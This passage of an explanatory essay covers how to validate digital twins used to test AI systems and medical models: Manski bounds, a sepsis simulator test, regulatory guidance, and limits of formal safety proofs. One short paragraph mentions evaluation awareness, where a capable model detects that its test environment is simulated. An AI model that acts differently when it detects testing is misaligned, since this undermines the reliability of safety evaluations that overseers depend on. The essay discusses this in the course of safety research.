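- If the treatment would have harmed none of them, the overall rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0% = 12%.
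- If it would have harmed all of them, the rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 100% = 52%.

The true rate must lie between 12% and 52%, whatever the doctors' reasons were. A twin that predicts 60% is therefore wrong, but the records can't show whether one that predicts 30% is right.

In general, if people took the action in a share p of cases and a share h of those ended in harm, the harm rate H if they always took it satisfies

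p · h ≤ H ≤ p · h + (1 − p)

This is a version of a result that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. The bounds are 1 − p apart, so they are narrow only for common actions. In the brake example, half the drivers braked hard and 98% of them stopped in time, so the success rate if the whole fleet braked hard must lie between 49% and 99%. Both twins' predictions fall within that range, so the test does not rule out the wrong twin.

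Longer sequences of actions make the bounds much wider. If doctors choose a certain treatment 60% of the time at each of four independent decisions, only 13% of patients receive it all four times, so the bounds are 87 percentage points apart.

Cornish and colleagues reduce this problem by testing the twin on groups of patients for whom the sequence is common. For example, few patients may receive a drug for four hours in a row, but most of those whose blood pressure stays low might. The researchers include each patient who fitted the group's description for as long as their treatment followed the sequence. They use the real results of patients who received the whole sequence. For the others, they assume the lowest possible result when calculating the lower bound and the highest possible result when calculating the upper one. They prove that narrower bounds would require extra assumptions.

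### A test on intensive-care records

Cornish and colleagues used this method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with records of the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every hour, doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, which the researchers grouped into 25 combinations.

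They used 583 of the patients to choose which predictions to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. They chose 721 combinations of a measurement, a time, a treatment sequence and a group of patients. For each combination, they tested whether Pulse's average fell below the lower bound and whether it rose above the upper one, for a total of 1,442 tests. They ran 26,115 simulations and used a statistical method that limited the chance of even one false refutation to 5%.

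Pulse failed 85 of the tests, and the failures covered nine of the 14 measurements. The most common were in chloride (24), sodium (21), potassium (13) and skin temperature (10). The errors were consistent in direction. For example, Pulse underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. It failed 281 tests under a less strict, approximate method, but only 22 of 690 under Manski's original bounds, which cannot use what happened to patients during treatment.

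Most of the refutations may be due to Pulse's starting values rather than to how it simulates the treatments. The researchers could set a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of blood pressure at the start, but the version of Pulse they used gave everything else a default value. Of the 85 refutations, 83 concerned measurements that started from a default. A developer should therefore check the starting values before rewriting the equations for fluids and drugs.

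The other 1,357 tests do not show that the twin's predictions are right, because the bounds may be too wide to reveal some errors. The method also needs a lowest and highest possible value for each measurement. The researchers set these at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the values seen in similar patients, and treated anything beyond a limit as equal to it. The tests can therefore miss errors in the size of extreme values, which may matter most to someone assessing risk.

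Even so, the method is better than comparing predictions directly with the records. In one pair of examples, Pulse's predictions of blood bicarbonate looked closer to the records in the case the bounds refuted than in the case they did not, so a tester who looked only at the match would have trusted the wrong prediction.

### Why validation expires quickly for AI systems

Suppose a health chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one in 10,000. Measuring that rate to within about 10% takes a million conversations, or 50 days. If the developer changes the chatbot's instructions every two weeks, no version lasts long enough for anyone to check the twin's prediction this precisely.

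The developer does not have to repeat all of the validation after each update. If the twin runs the real chatbot, the simulated users may still be accurate, and testers can concentrate on conversations in which the new version replies differently. If the twin uses a surrogate of the chatbot instead, the developer must retrain the surrogate and check its fidelity again. OpenAI compared its replay forecasts with real use across several versions, a rare example of repeated validation, though a change of software later interrupted the comparison.

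People also change their behaviour in response to an AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without its test driver stepping in. The result may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The cars' success would then have changed the mixture of situations they face, which is p(x) in the notation used for risk. A chatbot could have the same effect if its good advice led people to rely on it for emergencies instead of calling a doctor.

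In a 2025 proposal for proving limits on the risk of robots and vehicles, He and colleagues suggest separating the parts of the environment that the AI system influences from those it does not. Testers can simulate the weather, which the system does not influence, from past data. For the parts it does influence, He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst behaviour that is reasonable given the law and what experts know. This is sensible, but it depends on classifying each part correctly. He and colleagues suggest that testers can model other drivers from ordinary traffic data, as if the AI system had no effect on them, but Dalrymple and colleagues question that assumption.

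Data from an old version of a system can't show how often a new ability causes harm. Suppose the health chatbot is now able to order repeat prescriptions. The old version never ordered any, so p in the formula for the bounds is zero, and the harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however many old conversations the developer collects. The developer could instead release the feature to a small group, have a pharmacist approve every order, and use the results to build and check that part of the twin.

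Evaluation awareness can make a twin's accuracy depend on which AI system is inside it. A more capable model may detect that an office is simulated when a less capable one did not, so a tester cannot assume that an environment that gave accurate results for the last model will do so for the next.

### What medical regulators ask for

Regulators of medicines and medical devices have turned validation into a set of formal questions. Balmus and colleagues trace the approach to V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. It introduced the context of use, the specific purpose for which someone wants to rely on a model. A model is credible or not only for that purpose. In 2023, the FDA issued guidance that extended the standard. In January 2026, the International Council for Harmonisation, whose guidelines apply in the United States,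 Europe and elsewhere, adopted M15, the first international guideline on using models in drug development.

Both the FDA's guidance and M15 ask developers to state the question they want to answer, the context of use, how much the decision will depend on the model, and what would happen if the decision were wrong. The last two together determine the "model risk", and a higher risk calls for stricter verification and validation.

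These documents concern models of patients, drugs and devices, but the questions suit a twin of a chatbot just as well. The same twin could face very different demands:

| | Choosing which of two versions to try with volunteers | Releasing a version without a human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Rank the versions by how often they withdraw correct advice | Estimate how often the public will receive dangerous advice |
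| Influence of the twin | Low: the volunteers' results will settle the matter | High: there is no other evidence |
| Consequence of an error | A less useful trial | Missed emergencies |
| Suitable validation | The twin ranked earlier versions correctly | The twin predicted real failure rates in independent data |

The FDA accepted the diabetes simulator for a similarly narrow purpose, allowing simulated tests to replace animal trials but not human ones.

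M15 also covers how far a developer is departing from normal practice. Using virtual patients to answer a question that would usually need a clinical trial is a large departure. M15 encourages validation with independent data in all cases and says it may be essential when the risk is high. The FDA's guidance lists eight kinds of evidence, one of which is a comparison of a model's predictions for a whole population with clinical data, without matching individual patients. The argument about hidden causes applies here too, so the comparison is much stronger if the data come from a randomised trial than from ordinary hospital records.

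Balmus and colleagues apply the questions to a simulated trial of inclisiran, a cholesterol drug, in 204,691 virtual patients. The simulation predicted that the drug would reduce major cardiovascular events by 25.2% over five years. No real trial had measured this effect at the time, so the prediction depended entirely on the model. But regulators had already approved the drug for lowering cholesterol, and a real trial was in progress. Balmus and colleagues therefore rate the model's influence as medium and the consequence of an error as low to medium. They also note that the simulation's researchers reported assessing the model risk but did not show the assessment.

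For each of five organ systems, Balmus and colleagues picked the simulated trial that came closest to meeting M15, and four of the five did not define a context of use. Most of these studies appeared before regulators adopted M15, so they did not break any rule, but the idea of a context of use dates from 2018. Without a stated purpose, nobody can judge whether the validation was sufficient.

The rules also don't specify much of the practical work. Cornish and colleagues see a large gap between high-level guidelines such as V&V 40 and a procedure that a tester can carry out. According to the September 2026 review by Balmus and colleagues, regulators still have little experience of applying the rules to models that link cells, tissues and organs. They also have no guidance on managing models that update continuously, although continuous updating is what distinguishes a true digital twin from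 other simulations.

### Can a proof replace validation?

Some researchers hope to go beyond testing and prove that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it does not. The environment model in a digital twin could serve as the world model.

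Some researchers cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but once engineers had a better theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This supports using models in general. However, bridge theory describes steel and gravity, which behave the same way after a new bridge opens, while people may change their behaviour after a new AI system is released.

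A proof of this kind applies to the real world only where the world model is accurate. Suppose a verifier proves that a warehouse robot will never hit anyone, using a model in which people move at up to two metres per second. Even if the proof has no errors, the robot could still hit someone who runs faster than that.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

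(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Guaranteeing 99.99% safety over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 10 million. Because ε describes how the model compares with the world, it has to come from validation rather than from the proof. By the rule of three, showing that a model is wrong less than once in 10 million steps would take about 30 million steps without an error.

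Some world models deserve more trust than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

- Level 0: there is no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data.
- Level 1: the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learning system generates models of cause and effect, and testers check whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
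- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the models of cause and effect.
- Level 4: a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model is necessary, because the safety requirement holds in every possible world.

Generated video is at level 1, as are language models that play users. A rule that a robot's software never requests a speed above one metre per second could reach level 5, because it concerns only the software's output. But we can't tell from such a rule whether the robot will hit anyone. Even level 4 has limits, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can work out from physics alone.

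People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing things that people might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. For the warehouse robot, the list could include people running. But a broad enough list may rule out any useful system. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever a pedestrian did could hardly drive past a pavement, because someone might step into the road.

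He and colleagues argue that in many formal methods, the model has to allow for so much to cover every rare case that the proven limit on the risk becomes too high to be useful. They propose proving complete safety only where that is feasible, testing the remaining situations by sampling, and showing that the total failure rate is below a chosen threshold. Developers could then lower the threshold as the system and the evidence improve.

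This is more practical, but it also needs validation. In the proof, testers have to add the gaps between simulation and reality to the simulated failure rate, and He and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps are hard to calculate. Suppose the target is one failure in 10,000, and testers can show only that the environment gap is no more than one percentage point. They would not be able to prove a failure rate below 1%, which is 100 times the target, even if the simulated system never failed.

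Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for uncertainty that the builders know about, but it does not help with a cause of failure they never thought of.

Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But a tester may not be able to extract or check a model inside an AI system. A guarantee also has to cover every way things could go wrong, not just the one way a dangerous plan needs to succeed. And the reply does not apply to everyday failures, since a chatbot can give deadly advice without understanding the world well.

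The third reply is the strongest. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. A tester who runs a million simulations assumes that the simulated people behave like real ones, but may never say so. Once the assumption is explicit, others can challenge it, and the system can check it during operation. The warehouse robot could measure how fast people are moving and stop as soon as anyone exceeds two metres per second. The proof would then have to cover the time the robot needs to detect this and stop, and it would depend on the sensor working, which is much easier to test than the behaviour of everyone who might walk into the warehouse.
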